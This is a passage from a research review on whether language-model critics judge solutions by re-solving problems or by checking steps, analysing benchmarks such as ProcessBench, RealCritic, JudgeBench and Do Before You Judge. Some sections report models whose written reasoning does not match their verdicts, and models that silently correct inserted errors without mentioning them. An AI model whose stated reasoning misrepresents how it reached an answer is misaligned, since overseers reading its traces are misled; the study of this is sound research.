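So the critics must have got better at judging, but they may not have re-solved less. Re-solving wasn't a reason for the filter to remove a trace, but the filter probably removed many traces that contained it, because a critic that solves the problem and never labels the steps fails the format requirement. A critic could still pass by solving the problem first and then labeling every step correctly. Khalifa and colleagues didn't count re-solving before or after fine-tuning, so the improvement could have come from less re-solving,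 better step checking, or both.

Two of their other comparisons suggest that attention to steps matters. When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview to find the first wrong step before giving its verdict, its score on OlympiadBench rose from 50.6 to 65.4 without fine-tuning. This gain was about two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning, even though the share of unusable critiques went up. The benefit depended on the wording, since asking for a label on every step lowered the score to 40.1.

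In the second comparison, Khalifa and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on traces selected only for a correct final judgement. A trace could pass this looser filter even if it blamed the wrong step. The resulting critic was clearly worse than one trained on about half as many traces with every step labelled correctly. They tested the critics by having them guide another model's search for solutions to MATH problems. In such a search, the critic has to score unfinished solutions, which have no final answer to compare with its own.

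### How often critics re-solve

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to reporting how often critics re-solve the problem. In this benchmark, a critic comments on a solution, corrects it if necessary, and gets credit if the resulting answer is right. A critic could therefore do well by ignoring the solution and solving the problem itself. To discourage this, the prompt told critics to judge the steps in order, stop at the first error and continue the solution from there.

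Tang and colleagues also wrote a check for two kinds of cheating: solving the problem before criticising, and pointing out an error but then writing a separate solution instead of addressing it. Experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen critiques and found that 98% followed the required procedure. Tang and colleagues decided that the check wasn't needed as a regular step, so they didn't screen critiques out of the benchmark's results.

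Two violations in 100 is a low rate, though the sample is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. But it is weak evidence about reasoning-trained critics. Five of the six critics in the benchmark were ordinary models, and Tang and colleagues don't break the figure down by model. The sixth, o1-mini, is reasoning-trained, but OpenAI doesn't show users its chain of thought. The reviewers could read only its final critique, written in the order the prompt required, and o1-mini could have solved every problem before it started writing.

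Reasoning-trained models seem to re-solve often when the task is easy. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Phan, Nguyen and colleagues report that strong reasoning models often solved the BIG-Bench Mistake puzzles directly instead of looking for the wrong step. They don't give a rate, but it was enough of a problem that they told the models not to solve the puzzles. A critic prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes a similar instruction.

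To count properly how often critics re-solve the problem, researchers would need to label the passages of many reasoning traces. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) did this for a different task, in which models write a program to solve a problem such as finding a free slot in two calendars. The models often worked out the answer themselves, and the researchers could compare 1,314 of these answers with the programs' output. But the automatic labelling was unreliable on traces where placeholders stood in for values. A person read ten paragraphs that the labeller had marked as solving and agreed with only four. The other six discussed how the program would behave or what a constraint meant.

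Labelling critics' traces would probably be even harder, because on an easy problem checking every step amounts to solving it. In a trace printed by Khalifa and colleagues, their fine-tuned critic judges a solution for the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. The critic recomputes the block's original surface area as 2(8 + 8 + 4) = 40, works out that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones, and agrees that the area is still 40. It solved the whole problem by going through the generator's steps in order.

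The difference between checking a step and re-solving the problem is clearer on harder problems. In another example, QwQ-32B-Preview judged a geometry solution that gave a line's length as 4 + 5 = 9. The critic pointed out that the length should be 5 + 7 = 12 according to the problem, and rejected the solution without trying to find the required diameter.

### Verdicts that don't follow from the written reasons

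Even a perfectly labelled trace would be misleading if the verdict didn't depend on it. Tang and colleagues had graduate students examine critiques that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary model, wrote about solutions to MATH problems. The verdict was right in 81.3% of critiques. But in 26.0% of all critiques, the verdict was right and the analysis was poor because it either missed the true error or claimed an error in a correct solution. So about a third of the right verdicts came with reasons that didn't support them.

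*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of a critic's explanation contradicting its verdict. The problem was to count certain triples of whole numbers. The right answer was 48, and the solution gave 54. A critic with no training in verification correctly rejected the solution, but in its explanation it calculated 54 and noted that this matched the solution.

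The reverse also happens in a reasoning-trained critic. The 14B model that Khalifa and colleagues tested doubted several steps of an Olympiad geometry solution and noticed that a symmetry argument lacked a proper reason. It still wrongly accepted the solution on the grounds that the answer was correct, though it had never worked out the answer. These are single examples that researchers chose to print, so they don't show how common such mismatches are in reasoning-trained critics.

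### Errors that models correct without mentioning them

The strongest reason for caution comes from experiments by Phan and colleagues, which tested models on solving problems, not on judging someone else's solution. A reasoning model first writes its thinking, then a final answer for the user. For each problem, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write the opening of a chain of thought, ending in an arithmetic mistake. They put this at the start of the tested model's thinking and let the model continue.

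In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. In its thinking, the model subtracted 6 from 16 and calculated that Janet makes $20. In its final answer, it used 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves 9 eggs, and gave the correct total of $18 without mentioning the correction.

The three models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 often corrected mistakes silently, meaning that they reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking but still gave the right answer. They did this in 55% to 77% of cases on GSM8K and 41% to 58% on 500 problems from MATH. On GSM8K, they openly corrected the mistake in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the mistake in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of MATH cases, and silently corrected it in 20% and about 6% (the paper's text gives 10.8% for MATH, but its detailed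 results give 5.8%).

Silent corrections were rare when nobody inserted an error. On GSM8K, between 0.2% and 1.9% of answers were right after wrong thinking, partly because the models' thinking was rarely wrong. But even when it was wrong, they recovered only about one time in ten or less, much less often than from inserted errors. This is likely because models have trouble detecting their own mistakes, whereas almost any model can detect an inserted error like 3 + 4 = 6. A critic judging another model's work is in some ways closer to the second case, because the mistakes aren't its own.

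### Hiding the question

Both test sets are public, so the models might have memorized the answers. To check, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. The distilled models silently corrected 69% to 72% of the errors in the new problems, so memorization doesn't explain the effect.

The models might also have ignored their faulty thinking and solved the problem again in the final answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues removed the question after the thinking was done, leaving the model only its corrupted reasoning to work from. The table gives the percentage of problems where the thinking was wrong but the final answer was right.

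| Model | GSM8K, question visible | GSM8K, question hidden | MATH, question visible | MATH, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 12.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| R1-8B | 55.1 | 41.4 | 41.0 | 33.0 |
| R1-14B | 77.4 | 62.0 | 58.2 | 43.8 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 66.8 | 53.8 | 46.2 |

The distilled models kept between 75% and 90% of their silent corrections without the question. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models aren't simply ignoring the thinking and re-solving the problem.

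This control doesn't distinguish a model that noticed an arithmetic error from one that redid the whole calculation. In the printed example, the corrupted thinking still contains everything needed for the calculation: 16 eggs, three eaten, four used for muffins, $2 each. A model could solve the problem again from those numbers without seeing the question, and the printed answer does so, starting with 3 + 4 = 7. The control does show that the models didn't need the question's wording.

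Another test by Phan and colleagues makes re-solving look more likely. They ended the models' thinking right after the inserted error, so the models had to go straight to their final answers. Qwen3-4B then got 81% of the GSM8K problems right, and the distilled models got between 67% and 80%. With so little thinking to draw on, the models must have done most of the solving while writing the answer, which they can evidently do for grade-school problems whatever their thinking contains.

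Phan and colleagues also tested whether silent correction is linked to finding errors in other people's solutions. They averaged each model's internal activity while it wrote silently corrected answers, subtracted the average for ordinary answers, and added the difference back into the model while it looked for the earliest wrong step on ProcessBench. This raised F1 by 2.1 to 2.4 points in all four models, while subtracting the difference lowered it by 1.8 to 4.9 points. Whatever drives silent correction therefore seems to play some part in locating errors too. It could be a tendency to check steps or to recalculate, or just general suspicion, since the words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "however" and "Nope".

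### Re-solving on the page and re-solving as a cause

A full solution in a critic's trace shows that the critic re-solved the problem, but the critic may have re-solved it even if the trace contains no full solution. The models in the duck example gave answers that their thinking didn't contain, so a critic could presumably compare a solution with an answer that it never wrote down, at least on easy problems.

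Critics can also do well without writing anything. Khalifa and colleagues trained classifiers that read a problem and a solution and output only a score. The classifiers used the same reasoning-trained base model as their critics that write out reasoning, but about 100 times as many step labels. On ProcessBench verdicts, these critics beat the classifiers by at most 8 points, though the lead reached 15 points on 200 Omni-MATH problems when the critic had to keep rechecking its work. Much of the verdict accuracy therefore doesn't depend on written re-solving or checking.

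A written solution also doesn't show what caused the verdict, because the critic might have caught the faulty step without it. Researchers could test this by changing the answer in the critic's trace to match the generator's, much as Phan and colleagues planted a wrong sum in Janet's problem, and seeing whether the critic still rejects the step.

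## Whether better solvers are better critics

Critics' traces don't reliably show how they reach their verdicts, but researchers can also look for re-solving without relying on traces. If critics find errors by re-solving, models that solve more problems should be better critics, and several comparisons have found that they are. This is only limited evidence of re-solving, because whatever makes a model good at solving problems probably also makes it good at following someone else's argument. Looking at which solutions critics misjudge, and on which tasks, is more informative. Nearly all the evidence of this kind concerns verdicts, and none of the researchers asked critics to name the earliest wrong step.

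### Measuring what a critic adds

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) is the largest comparison, with 37 open models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 21 had been trained further to act as assistants. The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 assistants are ordinary models, while the Qwen3 models and those distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning-trained. The other 16 were base models without this further training, used mainly to see what it changes.

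Every model solved problems from nine benchmarks. Three were synthetic puzzles (Sudoku, 3SAT and matrix multiplication), two were mathematics tests (GSM8K and the harder competition AIME), and four tested common sense or knowledge (CSQA, GPQA and two parts of MMLU). The models then judged their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. Each critic wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". Critics were prompted to judge whether the reasoning in an answer was sound, so they presumably saw worked solutions and not just final answers.

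Lu and colleagues wanted to know how useful a critic would be as a filter, where the generator keeps trying until the critic accepts a solution. They defined verifier gain as

gain = precision − generator's accuracy,

where precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Suppose a generator gets 50 of 100 problems right, and a critic accepts 40 of the 50 correct solutions and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted solutions, 40 are correct, so precision is 80% and the gain is 30 points.

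If critics found errors only by re-solving the problem, their gain would depend heavily on whether they make the same mistakes as the generator. The table shows this dependence for the same generator and four-option questions.

| Critic that re-solves | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 60%, mistakes unrelated to the generator's | 60% | 13% | 82% | 32 points |
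| Solves 60%, shares 60% of its mistakes | 60% | 24% | 71% | 21 points |
| Always reaches the generator's own answer | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

The bottom row is the extreme case of a model judging its own work. When the critic always agrees with the generator, its agreement is no evidence of whether the answer is correct.

Verifier gain ignores how many correct solutions a critic rejects, so a critic that solves only 10% of free-text problems, and never shares a mistake with the generator, would have perfect precision. The gain also depends on the generator's accuracy. The critic that gained 30 points with a generator that is 50% accurate gains only 7 with one that is 90% accurate.

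Like the pooled AUC, verifier gain mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose a generator always solves half of the problems and almost never solves the others, and the critic accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. Precision is about 99%, for a gain of 49 points. But if the generator keeps trying on a hard problem, the critic will eventually accept a wrong solution, so the real gain is close to zero. Lu and colleagues checked the measure by running the filter on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains tracked the real ones, so the measure seems fine for ranking pairs of models, though perhaps not for estimating how much a critic helps.

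### Judging your own answers

Critics' accuracy rose with their accuracy as solvers. But better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, and better solvers gained no more from this than weaker ones. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers and most from judging those of other families. The ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models showed some ability to improve on their own answers.

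One would expect this if critics re-solve the problem. A model that solves a problem a second time will often repeat its mistake and agree with its first answer. A model from another family is more likely to make a different mistake, so the two answers disagree and expose the error.

But step checking would produce the same pattern if models have trouble spotting errors in steps they would have written themselves. Lu and colleagues offer a third explanation, that reasoning-trained models already check their work while solving. They searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for the ordinary families. A second check would then find little that the first had missed. Counting keywords is crude, since "wait" may not introduce a real check, but the difference is very large.

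Part of the pattern also arises because a strong model judging itself is judging a strong generator, which leaves little room for gain, while the average over other families includes many weak generators. This can't explain why strong models accept more of their own wrong answers. Their remaining errors may be subtler, or the models may make the same errors when judging as when solving.

Lu and colleagues then tested the role of similarity. They took the three smallest assistants from each family and measured how similar each pair's solutions were, using a model that turns texts into vectors. Critics accepted wrong answers more often when the pair's solutions were more similar, and between families the gain fell as similarity rose. A second measure of similarity, the probability that the critic's own model would assign to the generator's text, gave the same result between families. Within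 families, gains were too small to show a clear trend.

These results are hard to reconcile with the assumption behind Chen and colleagues' formula that a critic's answer is independent of the generator's. But they don't show that critics re-solve the problem. Two models can use similar wording without reaching the same wrong answer, and a critic might accept text simply because it reads like its own.

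Comparing models before and after training comes closest to showing what reasoning training adds. Qwen3 models solved 35.4% more after the later training and Qwen2.5 models 8.2% more. Both became better critics of other families, and both gained less from judging themselves. Qwen3 improved more as a critic of other families, as we would expect if critics re-solve the problem, but this is only two families. The comparison also starts from raw base models, which often have trouble even following the question format. The improvement from a base model to Qwen3 therefore includes everything that ordinary assistants like GPT-4o had already learned, while the ProcessBench gain is measured against such assistants.

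### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Critics were most accurate on tasks that models were also good at solving. But Lu and colleagues found that critics were more accurate relative to solvers, and gains were higher, on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME than on matrix multiplication and the four knowledge tests.

This is the study's best evidence that critics do something other than re-solve. In 3SAT, the solver chooses true or false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds. One of the printed problems has four variables, *a* to *d*, and six conditions, all of which hold if *d* is true. Eight assignments are therefore correct, and each is quick to check. A critic that worked out its own assignment and compared would reject many correct ones because they differed from its own, so critics that did well on 3SAT were probably testing the conditions.

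A matrix product has a single right answer, and a critic can do little to check it except calculate it again. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 numbers in the product is a sum of four products. A known shortcut is to multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector and compare the results, but at this size it still takes 48. On the knowledge tests, a critic that doesn't know the fact usually can't work it out from the solution.

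If critics only re-solved each problem and made their own mistakes, they would judge matrix products as well as Sudoku grids whenever they solved both equally often, because two wrong products almost never match. Lu and colleagues put the two tasks in different groups, so critics apparently did something else on at least one of them. They may have checked the rows and columns of the Sudoku grids, skimmed the matrices, or both.

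The four knowledge tests are less convincing because they are multiple-choice. Two wrong answers match more often on multiple-choice questions than on free-text ones, so answer format could account for some of the difference. Comparing a critic's accuracy with its solving accuracy can also mislead, because a critic that rejects every answer scores high accuracy on tests where generators usually fail.

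### Earlier comparisons of solving and judging

*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar split between tasks. It tested 17 models as generators and critics on 15 datasets. None of the models was reasoning-trained, and the critics gave only verdicts. Critique scores rose roughly linearly with generation scores. They were higher than generation scores in mathematics and code, but lower in what Lin and colleagues call algorithmic tasks, which were counting the objects in a list and repeating words according to instructions.

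The first half of this finding doesn't mean much, because Lin and colleagues scored generation by accuracy and critique by F1 on wrong solutions. A model that can't solve any free-text mathematics problem scores 0 as a generator, but it can get an F1 of 50.8 as a critic by guessing at random. The average critic scored 50.7 with worked examples in its prompt, so most of these models could hardly judge solutions at all. GPT-4 was a clear exception, at 86.0.

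The second half is more interesting because the scoring favours critics. Recounting a list and comparing totals is about the simplest way to check an answer by re-solving. Models that could count still judged counts badly, so they evidently weren't using this method well. Some rarely called a solution wrong. When Vicuna-13B wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, it called 4.8% of solutions wrong, though 51.6% were.

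Several models also departed from the general trend, so solving ability is evidently not the only thing that determines how well a model judges. The small model Phi-2 solved 45.2% of problems, slightly more than Vicuna-33B's 42.3%, but its critique score was 25.8 against Vicuna-33B's 51.8. In the other direction, Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge answers, scored 65.3, while the Llama 2 chat model of the same size scored 42.9 and GPT-3.5 scored 51.4. All three were tested without worked examples and reasoned before giving a verdict. GPT-3.5 reached 69.9 when it gave its verdict straight away, so it isn't clear that Auto-J was better than GPT-3.5.

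Lin and colleagues also found that at every size, models correctly judged many solutions to problems they couldn't solve. They take this to mean that models have knowledge they don't express when solving. But a critic that guesses, or that re-solves the problem and gets the wrong answer, will also judge many of those solutions correctly.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared solving and judging on the same problems. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept 350 questions that it had answered both correctly and incorrectly. The critic saw one right and one wrong answer to each question and had to choose the right one. It saw every pair twice with the order swapped, and an inconsistent choice counted as a failure. The four critics below are all ordinary models, and the figures are percentages.

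| Model | Maths, solved | Maths, judged | Coding, solved | Coding, judged | All, solved | All, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that judging ability is highly correlated with solving ability. The overall figures for the two are close, and the four models rank in the same order on both. But their prompt told the critic to write its own answer before looking at the pair, so the test itself included re-solving.

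In mathematics, all four models judged better than they solved, but they could have done so without checking any steps, because a model that re-solves the problem can still guess when its answer matches neither candidate. If GPT-4o chose correctly on the 58.9% of problems it solved and on half of the others, it would score 79.5%. If it guessed afresh each time it saw the pair, it would be right both times on only a quarter of the others, and score 69.2%. Its actual score of 75.0% is between the two. Gemini's 64.3% is also between its figures of 53% and 69%, and the other two models are below theirs.

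In coding, every model was worse at judging programs than at writing them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was worse by 24 points. A critic's own program doesn't help it much here, since two correct programs may share hardly any lines. To use its program as an answer key, the critic would have to run both programs on the same inputs, and these critics couldn't run code.

Tan and colleagues also tested reasoning-trained critics, but did not test how well those models solved the problems. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80.9% overall at its highest reasoning setting and DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1%, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4o. The gain was much larger in coding than in mathematics, where o3-mini led GPT-4o by only 12.5 points. In coding, o3-mini judged all 42 pairs correctly, compared with 92.9% for R1 and 59.5% for GPT-4o.

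Better solving alone probably doesn't explain the coding result, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved 88.1% of those problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Reasoning-trained critics were presumably also better at testing a candidate program, perhaps by tracing it by hand on a few inputs, which is closer to checking than to re-solving. Scores have since risen, and *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists 93.5 on this benchmark for the newer model Kimi-K3.

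### Why a correlation across models can't settle it

Suppose three models solve 30%, 60% and 90% of free-text problems and judge solutions, half of which are correct. If they judge by re-solving the problems, they accept 30%, 60% and 90% of the correct solutions and reject all the wrong ones, so their verdicts are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time.

Now suppose the same models never re-solve the problem. They accept every correct solution and notice the faulty step in 30%, 60% and 90% of the wrong ones. Their verdicts are again right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time. Size and training improve both solving and noticing faulty steps, so plotting verdict accuracy against solving accuracy gives the same line in both cases. Testing more models from the same few families wouldn't tell them apart.

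Re-solvers and step checkers make different mistakes, so as they improve, re-solvers accept more correct solutions and step checkers reject more wrong ones. The results of Lu and colleagues lean towards re-solving, because larger critics consistently accepted more correct solutions but showed no steady trend in accepting wrong ones. The results on ProcessBench's Omni-MATH problems lean towards step checking, because o1-mini's gain over Qwen2.5-72B came from finding more errors. The two results come from different tasks and models, and real step checkers also raise false objections, so neither is decisive.

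A bad solver that judges well would be much stronger evidence against re-solving, especially if it did better than re-solving and guessing allow. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, seem to have found several. They had eight models write mathematics questions, answer each other's questions and criticise each other's answers. Four were strong reasoning-trained models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale). A critic had to point to a specific error, but not necessarily the earliest one. With GPT-5.4's judgments taken as the truth, the models' accuracy in answering ranged from 16% to 99%, while the rate of agreement with their critiques ranged from 88% to 96%. For GPT-3.5, an ordinary model and the worst solver, the agreement rate was 95%. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than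 avoiding them.

This evidence has two problems. First, the critic of an answer had written the question and had its own answer, which had survived criticism from every other model, so it had something close to a reference solution. Second, for all eight models, the reported F1 equals 2*a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the agreement rate. For GPT-3.5, an *a* of 0.953 gives 0.976. An imperfect critic gets exactly this F1 only if it and GPT-5.4 never agree on one of the two possible verdicts. So the figures seem to cover only one kind of verdict, most likely the objections that critics raised. If so, GPT-3.5's objections were usually right, but the figures don't show how many errors it missed.

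The study's test of referees gives better evidence about checking. After a critic objected to an answer, the two sides could debate the objection, and a referee then ruled on it. When Marro and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and other weak models as referees, the rankings of the eight models were nearly identical to those based on human rulings. So a model may be able to rule on a specific alleged error in an answer that it couldn't have produced. But the critic had already pointed out the alleged error, and the referee was told to treat a concession by the defender as proof.

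*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) held the model fixed and varied its training, teaching small models either to solve problems or to judge solutions. Models trained to judge their own solutions also became much better at judging other models' solutions. Models trained only to solve improved little as critics, and some got worse. If critics mostly re-solved, training them to solve should have made them better critics. But these small models started with little skill at judging, so the result may not carry over to the long reinforcement learning that produced o1-mini or Qwen3. Training a model to judge also made it a better solver, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two abilities.

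## Accuracy on problems the critic solves and on those it fails

Comparisons between models can't separate re-solving from step checking, so it is more informative to compare a single critic's verdicts on problems it can solve with its verdicts on problems it can't. The idealised re-solver that Chen and colleagues describe would judge almost perfectly on the problems it can solve and reject nearly everything on the others, while a step checker's verdicts should differ less between the two groups.

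Three studies have compared verdicts in roughly this way. Nearly all of their critics were ordinary models, and none had to locate an error.

### Eleven critics on questions they solved and failed

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 ordinary models as critics: Llama 3.1 405B, four of Google's Gemini models, three of its open Gemma 3 models and three Mistral models. (CRITICBENCH is by a different group, whose first author is also called Lin.) Each critic answered the questions itself and then judged the answers of three generators, Ministral 8B and two smaller Llama 3.1 models. The 21 tasks were 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, three sets of grade-school maths problems and four dialogue tasks, which involved choosing which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Each task had 100 questions, so each critic gave 300 verdicts per task.

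The prompt for the maths and multiple-choice tasks told critics to solve the question themselves, compare final answers and then give a verdict. If ordinary critics ever re-solve problems, they should have done so on these tasks.

The table gives F1 scores for five of the critics on MMLU-Pro. This F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and the acceptance rate on correct answers, and it differs from the F1 that ProcessBench uses. The last column is the share of answers the critic accepted minus the share that were correct, in percentage points.

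| Critic | F1, questions it solved | F1, questions it failed | Excess acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.8 | 32.7 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.8 | 35.3 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.6 | 38.1 | 11.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 89.0 | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.4 | 54.9 | 17.2 |

The other six critics had similar gaps on MMLU-Pro. Across all the tasks, critics scored higher on the questions they had solved in every comparison but one, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.9 on the problems it solved and 100 on the few it failed. The grade-school problems are not much use here because the critics failed so few of them. On GSM8K, scores on failed questions ranged from 0 to 90.9, and a critic would get 90.9 by accepting five correct answers and making one mistake.

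### A critic that accepts everything

The gap on MMLU-Pro looks like strong evidence that critics need to solve a question to judge it. But a critic with no ability to judge would show the same gap. If a critic accepts everything, its acceptance rate on correct answers is 1 and its precision is *p*, the share of answers that are correct, so

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

A critic that accepts every answer scores 95 if 90% of the answers are correct and 33 if 20% are. The share of correct answers is probably much higher on the questions a critic solves than on those it fails, because the questions it solves are mostly easy ones that the generators usually solve too. Llama 3.1 405B's scores of 88.8 and 32.7 are about what a critic that accepted everything would get if 80% of the answers were correct in the first group and 20% in the second.

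A critic that judged solutions only by re-solving the problem, and that reached the same answers as before, would have an F1 of 100 on the questions it had solved and 0 on the others. All 11 critics scored well above 0 on the MMLU-Pro questions they had failed, so they weren't simply checking solutions against their earlier answers.

The critics were closer to accepting everything. Their acceptance rate exceeded the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and by 23 to 36 points on one of the dialogue tasks. Re-solving usually makes a critic reject more answers, unless it makes many of the same mistakes as the generator.

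### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Lin and colleagues saw the problem with their comparison and split the verdicts again by whether the generator's answer was right, which gives four groups. The critics judged correct answers more accurately than wrong ones, whether or not they had solved the question. So the correctness of the answer affected their accuracy more than their success on the question did.

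Wrong answers to questions that the critic had solved are the best test of re-solving, because a critic that re-solved the question would reject nearly all of them. On MMLU-Pro, even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% on this group. The paper calls this score an F1 in one place and an accuracy in another, but either way the critics accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash did well on this group and also had the least excess acceptance on MMLU-Pro.

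Ordinary critics didn't reliably use the right answer even when they could produce it. Perhaps they didn't really follow the instruction to solve the question first, or they did but were swayed by the worked answer they were given. Some may also have solved the question by luck the first time.

Lin and colleagues then calculated the partial correlation between whether the critic solved a question and whether it judged the generator's answer correctly, for each critic and dataset. This measure removes the linear effect of whether the generator's answer was right. Of the 33 partial correlations in their main results, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro they ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to solve.

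That conclusion is too strong, partly because even a critic that judged answers only by re-solving the question would not have a partial correlation of 1. Such a critic rejects a wrong answer whether its own answer is right or wrong, so solving the question makes no difference to the verdict in those cases. If half of the answers are correct and the critic solves half of the questions, independently of the generator, its partial correlation is 0.71.

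The figure drops further if success on one attempt poorly predicts success on the next. If the same critic solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the partial correlation between its success on a separate attempt and its verdicts is about 0.45. The critics on MMLU-Pro were well below this, so they were probably re-solving less than instructed. The correlations rose by about 0.35 on average when Lin and colleagues gave each critic its own earlier answer as a reference, so the measure can detect re-solving.

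### Experts, finance questions and a fairer comparison

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full worked answers. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test, after finding that 15 of its reference answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Six ordinary models answered all 200 questions. People marked each answer three times, under a rule to fail it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

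Five of the six models also served as critics, and each critic's verdict was the majority of five attempts. In one task, the critic judged a single answer. In the other, it saw a correct and a wrong answer to the same question and had to choose the correct one. It saw each pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if its choice changed. A critic counted as having solved a question if the experts had marked its own answer correct.

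Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A critic that accepts every answer has a kappa of 0 no matter how many answers are correct, so kappa avoids the artefact that inflates F1.

| Critic | Verdict, solved | Verdict, failed | Choice, solved | Choice, failed | Choice, failed, with expert's answer |
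|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

The choices between two answers are better evidence, because every pair contains exactly one correct answer, so the share of correct answers is the same in both groups. Ignoring ties, GPT-4o's 0.78 and 0.30 mean it chose correctly about 89% of the time on questions it had solved and 65% of the time on those it had failed. Phi-4 did no better than chance on questions it had failed.

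A critic that judges answers only by re-solving the question would usually have to guess when it fails the question, giving a kappa of about 0. Phi-4 fits this prediction. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did clearly better than chance, which could mean that they checked the answers. But they could also have solved the question on a later attempt, since the experts had marked only one answer per critic and the critics had five attempts at each judgement. Some pairs also contained an answer by Gemma 2 2B, the weakest generator, whose mistakes may have been easy to spot.

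Krumdick and colleagues probably widened the gap by having each critic judge its own answers along with those of the other five models. The critics were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. This could lower their accuracy only on the questions they had failed, because their own answers to the rest were right.

When the critic saw the expert's answer, it chose much better on the questions it had failed, with kappa rising from 0.30 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. This supports the view that the critics were held back by not knowing the answer, though it doesn't show that they tried to work it out when they had no reference. An expert's worked answer also gives a critic more to use than a final result, because the critic can compare the steps.

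On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five critics' kappa fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with an expert's answer edited to be wrong. With a reference from an unrelated question, it was 0.50, so the critics were evidently using the content of the reference. Occasionally a critic recognised that the edited reference was wrong and still graded the answer correctly, which it couldn't have done by comparing the answer with the reference.

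### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Lin and colleagues found weak correlations between solving and judging, while Krumdick and colleagues found that critics agree well with experts only on questions the critics can answer. Much of this disagreement arises because the same difference can look large on one scale and small on another.

A critic might solve half of the questions and give correct verdicts 85% of the time on those and 60% on the others. The correlation between solving a question and judging its answer correctly would then be only 0.28, which Lin and colleagues would call weak. If half of the answers in each group are correct and the critic's mistakes are split evenly between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, its kappa is 0.70 on the questions it solves and 0.20 on the others, which Krumdick and colleagues would call a clear difference. Both descriptions are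 accurate, and the correlation is low because the critic is still often right on questions it fails and sometimes wrong on questions it solves.

The two tests also differ in ways that could change the size of the effect. The critics in *Do Before You Judge* judged final answers, many of them multiple-choice, while those in *No Free Labels* judged long answers in which any mistake counted. Neither paper controls for question difficulty. The questions a critic fails are usually harder, with more steps and perhaps subtler mistakes, so its verdicts would be worse on them even if it never tried to solve them.

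### Sorting by difficulty

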